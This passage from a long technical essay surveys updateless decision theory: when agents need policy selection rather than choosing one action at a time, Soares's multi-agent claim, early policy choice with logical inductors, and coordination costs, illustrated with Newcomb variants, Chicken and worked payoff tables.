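One practical reason to settle for a stable policy is that the best one can be very hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given V is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. The problem is NP-hard even if no observation repeats, the agent has two actions at each observation, and no run of events is more than four steps long. It is also NP-hard if there is a single observation that can occur several times. With only one observation, UDT1.0 has exactly the same task as UDT1.1, so choosing for one observation at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty.

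In *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) identify a new class of problems with forgetful agents that an algorithm can solve efficiently. They reorder the agent's actions to get an equivalent problem in which its forgetting causes less difficulty. Their method applies only if the agent never forgets whether it has already been at its current decision point, so it doesn't help the absent-minded driver.

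*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several algorithms on 61 problems, including some in which an AI system can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems. Methods that look only for stability at every node handled much larger ones. Regret matching, the fastest of these, often converged orders of magnitude sooner than standard gradient methods and reached policies at least as good. However, a policy can be stable at every node without being the best, as with the driver who always exits and gets 1 when 2 was possible.

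## Is policy selection needed only when copies must coordinate?

Soares's claim about policy selection goes back to two notes in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory. Their equation ranks single actions, but they would prefer to rank policies. In one note, they say that this matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in their paper. In the other, they say that, as far as they can tell, it matters *only* in multi-agent dilemmas.

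The paper doesn't defend this. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger explains that the paper was meant to start closing a gap between mainstream philosophers and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that it skipped many interesting details.

Slepnev said on LessWrong that the stronger statement was wrong. Soares replied, in comments that Bensinger posted for him, that he knew of no situation where an agent needed the UDT1.1 revision without some sort of multi-agent coordination, and that he would like to hear of one.

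### Counting agents

The claim is false if "multi-agent" means only that more than one party has to act. In the amnesia version of the coloured-room game, one person acts alone on two days, with no predictor, and can still lose the $100 by choosing one action at a time. Policy selection is also not always necessary when there is a second party. The guard and the inmate are separate agents with different observations, but an updateless agent should cooperate in each role whatever it would do in the other.

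Counting predictors as agents too would make the label cover too much. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent in Newcomb's problem has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who showed in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a psychological twin has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In their version of the dilemma, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Newcomb's problem has the same four payoffs. Cooperating corresponds to leaving box A behind, and the twin's cooperation corresponds to box B being full.

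The number of agents can therefore depend on how someone describes the problem. If a twin makes the Prisoner's Dilemma multi-agent, then a predictor makes Newcomb's problem multi-agent, including the transparent version. But Soares gives the transparent version as an example of a case that doesn't need policy selection.

### One agent and a predictor's two estimates

A commenter answered Soares with a problem in which a single agent acts once. The agent is about to learn a mathematical fact O, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd. O is either 0 or 1, and the agent's prior gives each value a probability of one half. After learning O, the agent takes action 0 or action 1. A predictor doesn't know O but does know the agent's source code, and estimates two probabilities:

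- x, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O = 0;
- y, the probability that the agent takes action 1 if O = 1.

The agent's utility depends only on these estimates:

V = x − 100(x − y)².

The first term rewards the agent for being likely to take action 1 when O is 0. The second penalizes it heavily if it would behave differently when O is 1. Suppose the estimates are correct and the agent doesn't randomize, so x and y are each 0 or 1.

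| Action if O = 0 | Action if O = 1 | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −100 |
| 1 | 0 | −99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy is to always take action 1. But always taking action 0 is locally optimal, since changing only one answer would lower the payoff by 99 or 100. So an agent that holds its other answer fixed, and correctly expects it to be 0, will answer 0 both times. The commenter concluded that policy selection is guaranteed to solve the problem, but that intervening on a graph, as the published version of functional decision theory does, is not.

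An agent that is unsure what it would do if O had the other value can do much worse. On learning that O is 0, it should take action 1 if it thinks it is more than 49.5% likely to do so when O is 1. On learning that O is 1, it should take action 1 only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to do so when O is 0. If it puts both probabilities at 49.7%, it takes action 1 when O is 0 and action 0 when O is 1, for a utility of −99.

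If the agent can instead choose any probabilities, always taking action 1 is the only locally optimal policy. Starting from x = y = 0, raising x to 0.005 adds 0.005 to the first term and subtracts a penalty of only 0.0025, so V rises. Raising y to 0.005 then removes the penalty. Whatever y is, the best x is 0.005 higher, up to the limit of 1, and the best y is always equal to x. Only x = y = 1 meets both conditions. V is also smooth and concave, so in this case Radner's result covers probabilities as well as quantities.

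UDT1.0 can still go wrong. If it expects to take action 0 on the other observation, it sets x to 0.005 and y to 0, and gets 0.0025 instead of 1. It could correct its expectations and choose again, but x rises by only 0.005 at a time, so it would have to raise x 200 times to reach the best policy.

The objection therefore succeeds against the original claim, at least for agents that don't randomize. Agents that do randomize could end up with an inferior policy only if they misjudged their other answer.

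### Soares's weaker claim

Soares conceded that it was incorrect to say policy selection "only matters in multi-agent dilemmas", and said he hadn't thought of framing such problems in terms of predictors. He then proposed the weaker claim that policy selection matters only in situations that someone could *transform* into multi-agent problems, meaning problems where winning requires the agents to coordinate "logically-before making their observations".

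Something is logically prior in this sense if the agent settles it at a step of reasoning that doesn't depend on the observation, regardless of which comes first in time. Soares pictures several agents with the same decision algorithm meeting to coordinate, but the meeting is a figure of speech. His remarks to Carlsmith about two people in a stag hunt suggest how agents could coordinate without one. Both people notice which game they are in, make the same calculation with a little reasoning about the other player, and reach the same conclusion. The shared calculation determines what both of them do, though neither controls the other.

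Soares adds that the same two people would probably fail to draw identical pictures, even with a bonus for doing so, because each drawing would depend on personal details the other person doesn't share. To coordinate, they have to use a calculation that leaves such details out. In Dai's game, this means leaving out the copy's number.

The weaker claim deals with the counterexamples to the original one. The person with amnesia counts as two people, one for each day. In the problem with two estimates, one player chooses x and another chooses y, and they have to coordinate on high values.

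### Is the weaker claim circular?

Soares invited counterexamples to his classification, but it is hard to see how there could be any. Suppose UDT1.0 misses the best policy in some new problem and UDT1.1 finds it. The agent would then do better by settling its answers together, before its reasoning uses the observation, than by choosing them separately. But Soares defines a problem as "multi-agent" if it requires settling answers together in this way, so the new problem would confirm his claim whatever it was about.

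UDT1.1 is a procedure for settling every answer at a step that doesn't depend on the observation. If we substitute that description into the weaker claim, it becomes the claim that an agent needs to settle its answers together in advance only if winning requires it to do so. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone identify the problems that require this.

Transforming a problem into a team game also can't explain why only Dai's game needs policy selection, because we can treat *any* updateless problem as a team game with one player for each observation. The transformation works as well for transparent Newcomb's problem as it does for Dai's game.

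The transformation doesn't need copies. Suppose an insurer publishes one rule for phone claims and another for postal claims, and a regulator fines it if the rules conflict. The regulator reads the rules without simulating anyone, and perhaps nobody ever makes a postal claim. The best rule for phone claims still depends on the rule for postal ones.

Soares's question, whether all the instances of the agent need to coordinate beforehand, can still be helpful to ask about a new problem. But answering it requires saying what "need" means.

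One proposal is that the instances need to coordinate if at least one of them has no dominant action. Soares's claim is then not trivial. It holds for an agent that treats its other answers as fixed, because when every instance has a dominant action, choosing those actions one at a time produces the best policy.

It doesn't hold for every agent that conditions. As the 99% version of transparent Newcomb's problem showed, an agent that expects its two answers to match will one-box on an empty box, even though two-boxing is dominant there. So even in Soares's example, some updateless agents would gain from selecting a policy.

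This limit matters because Dai favours conditioning. In a comment reproduced in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Soares says that Dai doesn't endorse functional decision theory's emphasis on causal graphs. As Soares recalls, Dai wants a method that conditions on a probability distribution over logical facts, and this was one reason he declined to co-author the paper. So whether transparent Newcomb's problem needs policy selection depends partly on an issue that Soares and Dai disagree about.

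Under the proposal, some problems also count as needing coordination even though an agent could solve them without policy selection. Suppose the agent sees how a coin landed and answers A or B. A predictor pays $10 if the agent would answer A on heads, plus $5 if it would give the same answer on both faces. On heads, A is worth at least $10 and B at most $5, so A is dominant. On tails, the better answer is whichever one the agent would give on heads, so neither answer is dominant. But an agent that sees tails can work out that it would answer A on heads, so it can answer A too and collect $15. Its two answers have to match, but it can settle the heads answer first, without considering tails.

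### The same boxes under four rules

In transparent Newcomb's problem, each instance can decide for itself because of the rule for filling box B. A different rule can make policy selection necessary, even with the same boxes and predictor. The table compares four rules for a predictor that never errs. Each column heading gives what the agent must be disposed to do for the predictor to fill box B.

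| On full | On empty | One-box on full (standard) | One-box on both | Act differently on full and empty | Act the same on full and empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

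One rule fills box B if the agent would act differently depending on whether it sees the box full or empty. The best policy under this rule is to take both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty. The predictor then fills box B, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Taking only an empty box would earn nothing, but a perfect predictor never shows this agent an empty box.

The reverse policy, one-boxing on full and two-boxing on empty, earns $1,000,000. UDT1.0 acts this way under the standard rule, and here the policy is locally optimal. Changing only the action on a full box would reduce the payoff to $1,000, and changing only the action on an empty box would reduce it to nothing. A UDT1.0 agent that correctly expects to two-box on an empty box will therefore one-box on a full one, and vice versa. To gain the extra $1,000, it would have to change both actions at once.

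The difference remains if the predictor is right only 99% of the time. The best policy is then worth $990,990 and the reverse policy $990,010. The agent now occasionally sees an empty box, and the best policy requires it to leave the $1,000 when that happens.

A mistake costs far more if the predictor fills box B only for agents that would one-box on *both* full and empty. With 99% accuracy, always one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and always two-boxing is worth $11,000. But an agent that always two-boxes can't do better by changing one answer, because one-boxing only on a full box is worth $10,990 and one-boxing only on an empty box is worth $10,010. An agent that is certain it would two-box on the other observation will therefore two-box on this one too, and earn $979,000 less on average than if it always one-boxed.

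However, if this agent thinks there is even a 0.2% chance that it would one-box on the other observation, it should one-box on this one, because the possible gain is so large. Under the rule that rewards acting differently, the agent loses much less by making a mistake, but it can make one far more easily. With a perfect predictor, it should two-box on a full box only if it thinks it is more than 49.95% likely to one-box on an empty one. How much an agent loses by settling on an inferior policy can therefore be quite unrelated to how likely it is to do so.

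The last two columns show another case in which no fixed belief about correlation can replace policy selection. An agent that conditions on its choice and expects its two answers to match will two-box on both observations, whichever rule the predictor uses. It gets $1,001,000 if the predictor rewards acting the same, but $1,000 if the predictor rewards acting differently. An agent that expects its answers to differ gets the opposite results.

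All four rules are fair to UDT1.0 by Yudkowsky and Soares's test, which counts a dilemma as unfair if it rewards agents directly for their decision procedure, but not if it rewards them for what a predictor expects them to do. For example, it would be unfair for a predictor to pay only agents who choose the alphabetically first action *because* it comes first. The four rules pass because the predictor considers only what the agent would do with a full box and with an empty box, not how it decides. The new rules are more artificial than the standard one, but anyone who accepts the standard rule as fair has no obvious reason to reject the others.

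Soares's question still leads to the right verdict under all four rules. The two instances can decide separately under the standard rule, but they need to coordinate under the other three. However, we had to work out the payoffs to find out whether they needed to coordinate. The story is the same in every column, so it can't determine whether the agent needs to select a policy.

### Classifying problems by their payoffs

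In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski distinguishes three ways for an agent to think about what it controls. It can see itself as one physical instance and choose that instance's action, as all of its instances and choose one action for them all, or as its policy and choose the policy.

The table below covers the move from choosing one action for all instances to choosing a policy. Its entries apply to an updateless agent that controls every run with the same observation, treats its answers to other observations as fixed, and takes a dominant action whenever there is one. Predictors don't count as parties who act.

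UDT1.0 finds the best policy in the rows marked "only if it misjudges itself" in the last column, as long as it correctly predicts its answers to other observations. In the rows marked "yes", an agent can predict those answers correctly and still settle on a worse policy.

| Problem | Parties who act | Payoff structure | Can UDT1.0 miss the best policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | One | No observation to distinguish | No |
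| Counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail | One | A choice at only one observation | No |
| Alice and Bob's buttons, without instructions | Two | Both have the same observation | No |
| Counterfactual mugging, symmetric variant | One | Payoffs add up | No |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem, standard rule | One | A dominant action at each observation | No |
| Twin guard-inmate dilemma | Two | A dominant action at each observation | No |
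| Alice and Bob's buttons, with instructions | Two | A dominant action at each observation | No |
| $10 for A on heads, $5 for matching | One | Dominant action on heads, which settles tails | Only if it misjudges itself |
| Two grain depots | Two | One locally optimal policy, no dominant amounts | Only if it misjudges itself |
| Predictor's two estimates, with randomizing | One | One locally optimal policy, no dominant probability for x or y | Only if it misjudges itself |
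| Predictor's two estimates, without randomizing | One | Locally optimal policies worth 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Dai's numbered copies | Two | Locally optimal policies worth $5 and $10 | Yes |
| $10-or-$20 question | One | Locally optimal policies worth $10 and $20 | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem, box filled for acting differently | One | Locally optimal policies worth $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 | Yes |
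| Transparent Newcomb's problem, box filled for one-boxing on both | One | Locally optimal policies worth $1,000 and $1,000,000 | Yes |

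## How early in its reasoning must an agent fix its policy?

A UDT1.1 agent chooses its policy without using its observation. This is easy when the observation is a coin toss or the colour of a room, but an agent also learns things by thinking. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd in place of heads and even in place of tails. If the agent works out the digit before choosing a policy and finds that it is odd, it updates on its own calculation, so it ignores the even case and refuses to pay.

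For such an agent, a choice is logically prior to a calculation only if it rests on an earlier step of reasoning. Copies also need to rely on an earlier step, because they may think for different lengths of time. Suppose the copies in Dai's game keep ranking the policies as they think. After a minute, "A on 1, B on 2" is slightly ahead, but after an hour "B on 1, A on 2" is. If copy 1 stops after a minute and copy 2 after an hour, both take A and get nothing. They would win if both used the one-minute ranking, which both compute. But an early ranking draws on less knowledge, so an agent that goes back too far may choose a worse policy.

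### Probabilities for mathematical statements

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that mathematics already settles, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it, because the theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. Demski and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of bets. A common argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. This argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. In mathematics, a bookmaker who can calculate further than the bettor can win even against a reasonable bettor.

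In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction*, which requires only that an agent's beliefs not be *easy* to exploit. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on mathematical statements and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. The price of a statement at stage n is its probability, P<sub>n</sub>. No trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed sum. The probabilities improve as the market runs, but the early ones can be almost anything.

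An agent with an ordinary prior can go back to the probabilities it had before it saw a coin flip. A logical inductor has no such prior, according to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, which illustrates the resulting problem with an example. The agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1, while a powerful predictor thinks the two equally likely. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large bonus, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

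The best policy is to take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1, which is worth ½ × $5 + ½ × $110 = $57.50. Always taking $10 is worth only $10. But an agent that relies on its latest beliefs always takes the $10, because on 0 it has already missed the bonus, and on 1 its action can't affect what the predictor expects it to do on 0. The post compares the best policy to keeping secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, so that refusing gives nothing away when they do have a secret.

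### Choosing a policy with early beliefs

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed using the same logical inductor at two different stages.

1. Run the inductor to an early stage, m, which is much smaller than n.
2. Use the beliefs at stage m to estimate the expected utility of each available policy. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as its observation and returns an action.
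3. Pick the policy with the highest estimate, except on rare occasions when the agent tries a random one.
4. Run the inductor to stage n, give its beliefs to the policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

In one of Demski's examples, an agent that reasons to stage n chooses its policy at stage m = log n. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that reasons to stage 1,000,000 would choose its policy at about stage 20. One policy it could choose is to take whichever action looks best at stage 1,000,000, so it can still use everything it works out later if its early beliefs favour doing so.

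The random trials let the agent learn about policies it would otherwise never try. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 leads to a loss. Without trials, it would take the $5 every time and never discover its mistake.

Paul Christiano asked how Demski's proposal differed from UDT2, a later version of updateless decision theory in which policies are programs and the agent decides how long to spend choosing one. Demski replied that nobody could define UDT2 precisely, and that his proposal was only mostly updateless, to a degree that depends on m.

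### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, an agent faces Newcomb's problem with an opaque box B, but has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the agent reasons to stage 1,000,000 and the predictor only to stage 1,000. The agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and learn whether box B is full, as if the box were transparent.

If the agent waits until stage 1,000,000 and then does what looks best, it two-boxes, because by then it knows what is in box B and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. The predictor can't follow the agent's reasoning to the end, but it can learn that agents of this kind always two-box, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

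Now suppose the agent chooses its policy at stage 20. It can't yet tell what the predictor will forecast. But the predictor reasons well past stage 20, so it can reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. The table compares four simple policies, for a predictor that makes a correct forecast whenever one is possible.

| If the calculation shows box B full | If it shows box B empty | Forecasts that would come true | Payoff |
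|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

Only the first policy guarantees $1,000,000. An agent that chooses it at stage 20 will one-box at stage 1,000,000, even though it knows by then that box B is full.

Demski also considers predictors that act on probabilities. If the predictor fills box B whenever it thinks one-boxing at least 95% likely, the agent can one-box with a probability just above 95%, which is worth about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by p, the probability of one-boxing, then

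V = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

and the agent should one-box for certain.

In this problem, the agent needs to choose early, without updating on calculations, but it doesn't need to choose among whole policies. An agent that picked the single action "one-box" at stage 20 would also get $1,000,000. However, an agent that picked a single action at stage 20 in *every* problem would waste nearly all of its later thinking. A policy lets it ignore what it learns about box B and still use its later beliefs elsewhere.

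### Other problems, and a bridge

In the mugging with a digit of pi, Demski's agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to calculate by stage m. Its early beliefs don't have to be accurate. If it assigns probability q to "odd", paying changes V by −100q + 10,000(1 − q), which is a gain unless q is above about 99%. The agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because it can see at stage m that paying has no effect on the chance of termites.

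In another of his cases, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before it can tell whether it exists, it plants them. But its builders may have given it axioms or sensory data from which it can immediately infer that it exists, in which case even a very early choice of policy is too late.

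Demski thinks the proposal fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if it crosses as one of its random trials, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should therefore cross deliberately. But suppose it had a proof that crossing leads to 0. It would then never cross deliberately, so any crossing would be a random trial and would lead to 0. The agent can follow this argument itself, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and stays put. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays the proof, as long as m keeps growing with n.

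Demski hadn't checked this argument in detail, and Christiano didn't believe it. Christiano suggested asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski expected the trader to lose its money as soon as the theorem prover proved that crossing was bad, at least in inductors that immediately become certain of whatever they prove. He agreed that someone should check this more thoroughly.

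### Too early or too late

Demski calls his proposal a "dirty trick" because it depends on a careful choice of m, which he has no principled way to make. The agent's beliefs are still chaotic if m is too early a stage, but if m is too late, the agent already knows things it should have set aside. If m grows more slowly, the agent will pay even when Omega uses an easier digit of pi, but it will take longer to reach sensible policies in general.

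Richard Ngo suggested adding a third, earlier stage. An agent that took the logarithm twice would use its beliefs at about stage 4 to decide how to choose a policy from its beliefs at stage 20. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much but also make its earliest decisions sillier. He thinks no rule for choosing the stage can work for every prior. Stuart Armstrong wondered whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and immediately decide how to respond. Demski answered that its initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize one.

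How early an agent should fix its policy may depend on what the predictor knows. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor, Omega, asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and Omega first tosses it several times as a demonstration. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration that actually occurred, the agent should use that evidence and pay if it puts the probability of heads below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over what the agent would do after every possible demonstration, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay.

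The agent should therefore update on the evidence exactly when Omega's forecast does. For calculations, this suggests that the agent should fix its policy at a stage that the predictor or the other copy also reaches, such as the one-minute ranking in Dai's game. But the agent may not know which stage that is, and it may deal with several predictors that reach different stages.

### Racing to decide first

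Two years after his proposal, Demski argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that the problem went beyond finding the right stage. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, so a theory that avoids updating has no natural way to account for further thought. He suspected a connection with the trouble updateless agents have with each other.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. An updateless agent can commit to going straight, and an opponent that updates on this will swerve. But two updateless agents each want to commit before learning what the other will do. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision." With these payoffs, going straight looks better to any agent that thinks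 the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. If both agents believe this early on and commit to going straight, they crash.

Copies of one algorithm can coordinate by reasoning from their shared prior. Different agents have no reason to share a prior, and they can't discover each other's priors if they set aside everything they have learned. Demski still thought it wise not to update on ordinary observations, but he no longer thought it sensible not to update on mathematics. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

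One commenter replied that nobody can exploit an updateless agent for thinking more. If a clever opponent makes itself unable to swerve because it expects the agent to give way, the agent can remove the incentive by crashing. The commenter defined such an agent in terms of proofs about its own actions. Another commenter asked what would happen if a human with far less computing power refused to swerve, expecting the agent to simulate this and respond. The first commenter conceded that the agent would swerve. It loses for the same reason as the agent that simulates its predictor and then takes both boxes.

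Soto (2024) describes a general tradeoff in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi could be useful to an agent in many ways it can't foresee, but if the agent acts on the digit, it can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found a different one. The agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Either that decision depends on what the agent has learned, in which case the agent has already updated, or the agent is still relying on its old beliefs about what would be useful.

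Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self must still decide which facts should influence later actions, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AI systems would converge on the same clearly specified level of updatelessness.

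Another commenter on Soto's post proposed letting agents update on calculations but not on observations. This rule would never discourage an agent from thinking, and the commenter doubted that muggings based on mathematics would be common. But an agent following it would also two-box after simulating its predictor, so it would lose even in a problem without a mathematical coin. Soto questioned whether calculations and observations are sharply distinct, and whether other agents would accept the same rule.

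A third suggestion was to go straight just often enough that bullying does worse than cooperating. Suppose an agent goes straight with probability r against a bully, a driver who has committed to going straight. In the game above, the bully then averages 1 − 11r. Drivers who cooperate by taking turns to swerve each average 0, so r must be above 1/11, or about 9%. At that rate, the agent averages about −1.8 against a bully, compared with −1 if it always swerves. Soto answered that this, too, depends on priors, because the opponent might punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

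Soto's argument is strongest for agents with different priors. Copies of one algorithm have the same prior, though it may be a bad one.

### Would the agent rewrite itself?

An agent that can edit its own program might replace its decision rule with a better one. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would not want to do this, and they give what they call proof sketches.

For UDT1.1, Demski and colleagues assume only that a policy's value depends on its outward behaviour. For any policy that rewrites the agent's program, there is then another that behaves identically without the rewriting and has the same value, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent chooses its whole policy at once and never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made. They consider this unrealistic for a powerful agent.

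UDT1.0 does make later decisions, but it can have good reason to distrust them. One of their examples resembles the $10-or-$20 question, but the agent answers on two numbered occasions, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing a green button both times or $5 for pressing a red one both times. Here too, UDT1.0 can end up with the smaller sum. But if it could press green and also rewrite its program to press green next time, it would do so, because that would be worth $10 instead of $5.

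The first proof for UDT1.0 excludes such cases by assumption. The assumption is that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own action for the same observation. An agent stuck with an inferior locally optimal policy doesn't meet this condition. Demski and colleagues object to their own assumption because it amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

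In their next proof, the agent knows that its later choice will follow UDT1.0 but doesn't know what the choice will be. They assume that this choice will belong to the best pair of actions, and that a rewrite can change the agent's response to only one other observation. The agent must also know how good the later choice will be, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. These proofs show that UDT1.0 would keep its rule only where its separate choices are already coordinated.

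None of the proofs covers an agent that is still working out mathematics. For a logical inductor, the observation would be its full list of later beliefs, and a statement of that list is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability at an earlier stage. Demski and colleagues describe unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat that assigns probabilities to these long statements, so that changes in the inductor's probabilities become ordinary updates. His conditions aren't enough, because they still allow an inductor to be certain that its probabilities will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make a version of UDT1.0 possible for such agents.

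### Bound by an early mistake

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) asks how far back an updateless agent should go. If the agent should honour every commitment it would have made before it existed, it has to choose while knowing almost nothing about the universe. If it should only go back to its creation, it could make its commitments then, except that no agent can think of them all at once. The post mainly objects to using early *mathematical* beliefs, since an agent that was once wrong about mathematics might follow a bad strategy forever.

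Demski's 2017 agent can correct such mistakes in later problems because m grows with n, but m grows slowly. With base-2 logarithms, doubling n makes the agent choose its policy only one stage later.

In the discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT*, a commenter asks whether bad priors are a special problem for updateless agents. An updating agent could also start out convinced that a God who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. This objection is fair for beliefs that no evidence could overturn. But if evidence overturns a belief, an updating agent will drop it, while an updateless agent may keep making sacrifices for a possibility it knows to be false.

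*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* instead favours an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future, and then binds itself to that policy. LessWrong users call the result "Son of EDT". It should do well in any version of Newcomb's problem that it foresees. For example, if it foresees at stage 20 that it will meet a predictor it can simulate, it can bind itself to one-boxing and get $1,000,000. If it considers the problem only after simulating the predictor, it will take both boxes. According to the post, such an agent could also bind itself badly if it could rewrite its program from the moment it was created. But it might need to learn a lot of mathematics before it concluded that it should rewrite anything, and by then its choices would be better informed.

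## Can copies coordinate without computing the whole policy?

UDT1.1 coordinates an agent's copies by comparing every policy. Dai's game has only four, but the number grows exponentially with the number of decision points. Suppose an agent acts five times and receives one of two observations between each action and the next. Its policy has to give an action for every series of observations it might have received, including the empty series it starts with. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 decision points. With two actions available at each, the agent has 2<sup>31</sup> policies, or about 2.1 billion. If it went through the decision points once and compared the two actions at each, it would need only 62 evaluations.

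In general, with |A| actions, |O| possible observations and n steps, there are

N = 1 + |O| + |O|<sup>2</sup> + … + |O|<sup>n−1</sup>

decision points and |A|<sup>N</sup> policies. N grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with N, so the growth is *double-exponential*.

| Steps | Decision points | Policies | Evaluations in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
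| 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 62 |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 126 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9.0 × 10<sup>307</sup> | 2,046 |

In *UDT1.01* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor argues that no method can beat trial and error by much in every environment. For any policy, we can invent an environment that gives a reward of 1 to an agent with exactly that policy and 0 to any other. With 31 decisions of two options each, an agent trying policies in random order would need about 1.07 billion attempts on average to find the right one. Improving one decision at a time wouldn't help, because an agent that gets 30 right receives no more reward than one that gets none right. Diffractor therefore gives up on finding the best policy in every environment and looks for a method like UDT1.0 that usually finds a good one.

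### Improving an estimated policy

UDT1.01 starts from an estimate of what the agent already tends to do.

1. Estimate the probability of each action at every decision point.
2. On receiving an observation, calculate how V would change if the agent took each action there slightly more often.
3. Take the action for which V rises fastest.

With two actions, the agent only needs to know the sign of the slope. In the surprise game, the slope of V is 0.5 − 2p, where p is the probability that the agent fights the monster. The agent should therefore fight if it thinks it is less than 25% likely to fight, and play safe if it thinks it is more than 25% likely to fight.

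The agent can end up fighting about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin. Suppose it plays repeatedly and estimates p by the share of past rounds in which it fought. It fights in the first round, then plays safe until that share falls below one in four. After that, it fights every fourth round. Diffractor expects a logical inductor to behave similarly, with its probability of fighting hovering around 1/4.

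This works only if the monster can't predict individual rounds. The agent averages 0.5625 against a monster that is ready a quarter of the time, regardless of what the agent does in a given round. But a monster that can repeat the agent's calculation will be ready for every fight. The agent then gets nothing in those rounds and 0.5 in the others, for an average of 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by playing safe every time.

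At best, UDT1.01 finds a locally optimal policy, so it can still answer "$10" on both heads and tails in the $10-or-$20 question. It would answer "$10" on heads unless it thought it had more than a one-third chance of answering "$20" on tails.

Diffractor hopes that this matters less in large problems. Neural networks also improve by small steps, without any guarantee of finding the best solution, and they work well in practice. A policy with thousands of decision points might likewise offer many directions for improvement. This is a conjecture, as is the claim that a logical inductor's beliefs would settle at a local optimum. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the full algorithm in the eighth, but as of December 2025 the series index listed only five.

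### The copies have to revise in the same way

In Dai's game, copies that both follow the slope can alternate between choosing A on both numbers and choosing B on both numbers, as they did when learning from repeated play.

They can avoid this by revising one answer at a time. Suppose both copies start with "A on both numbers" and revise the answer for "1" first. Switching it to B raises V from $0 to $10. They then keep the answer for "2", because changing it would lower V. Both copies end with "B on 1, A on 2", so each can look up its own action and they win.

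However, each copy has to make *both* revisions, including the one for the number it didn't see, and the copies have to make them in the same order.

| Copy 1 starts with the answer for | Copy 2 starts with the answer for | Copy 1 takes | Copy 2 takes | Each gets |
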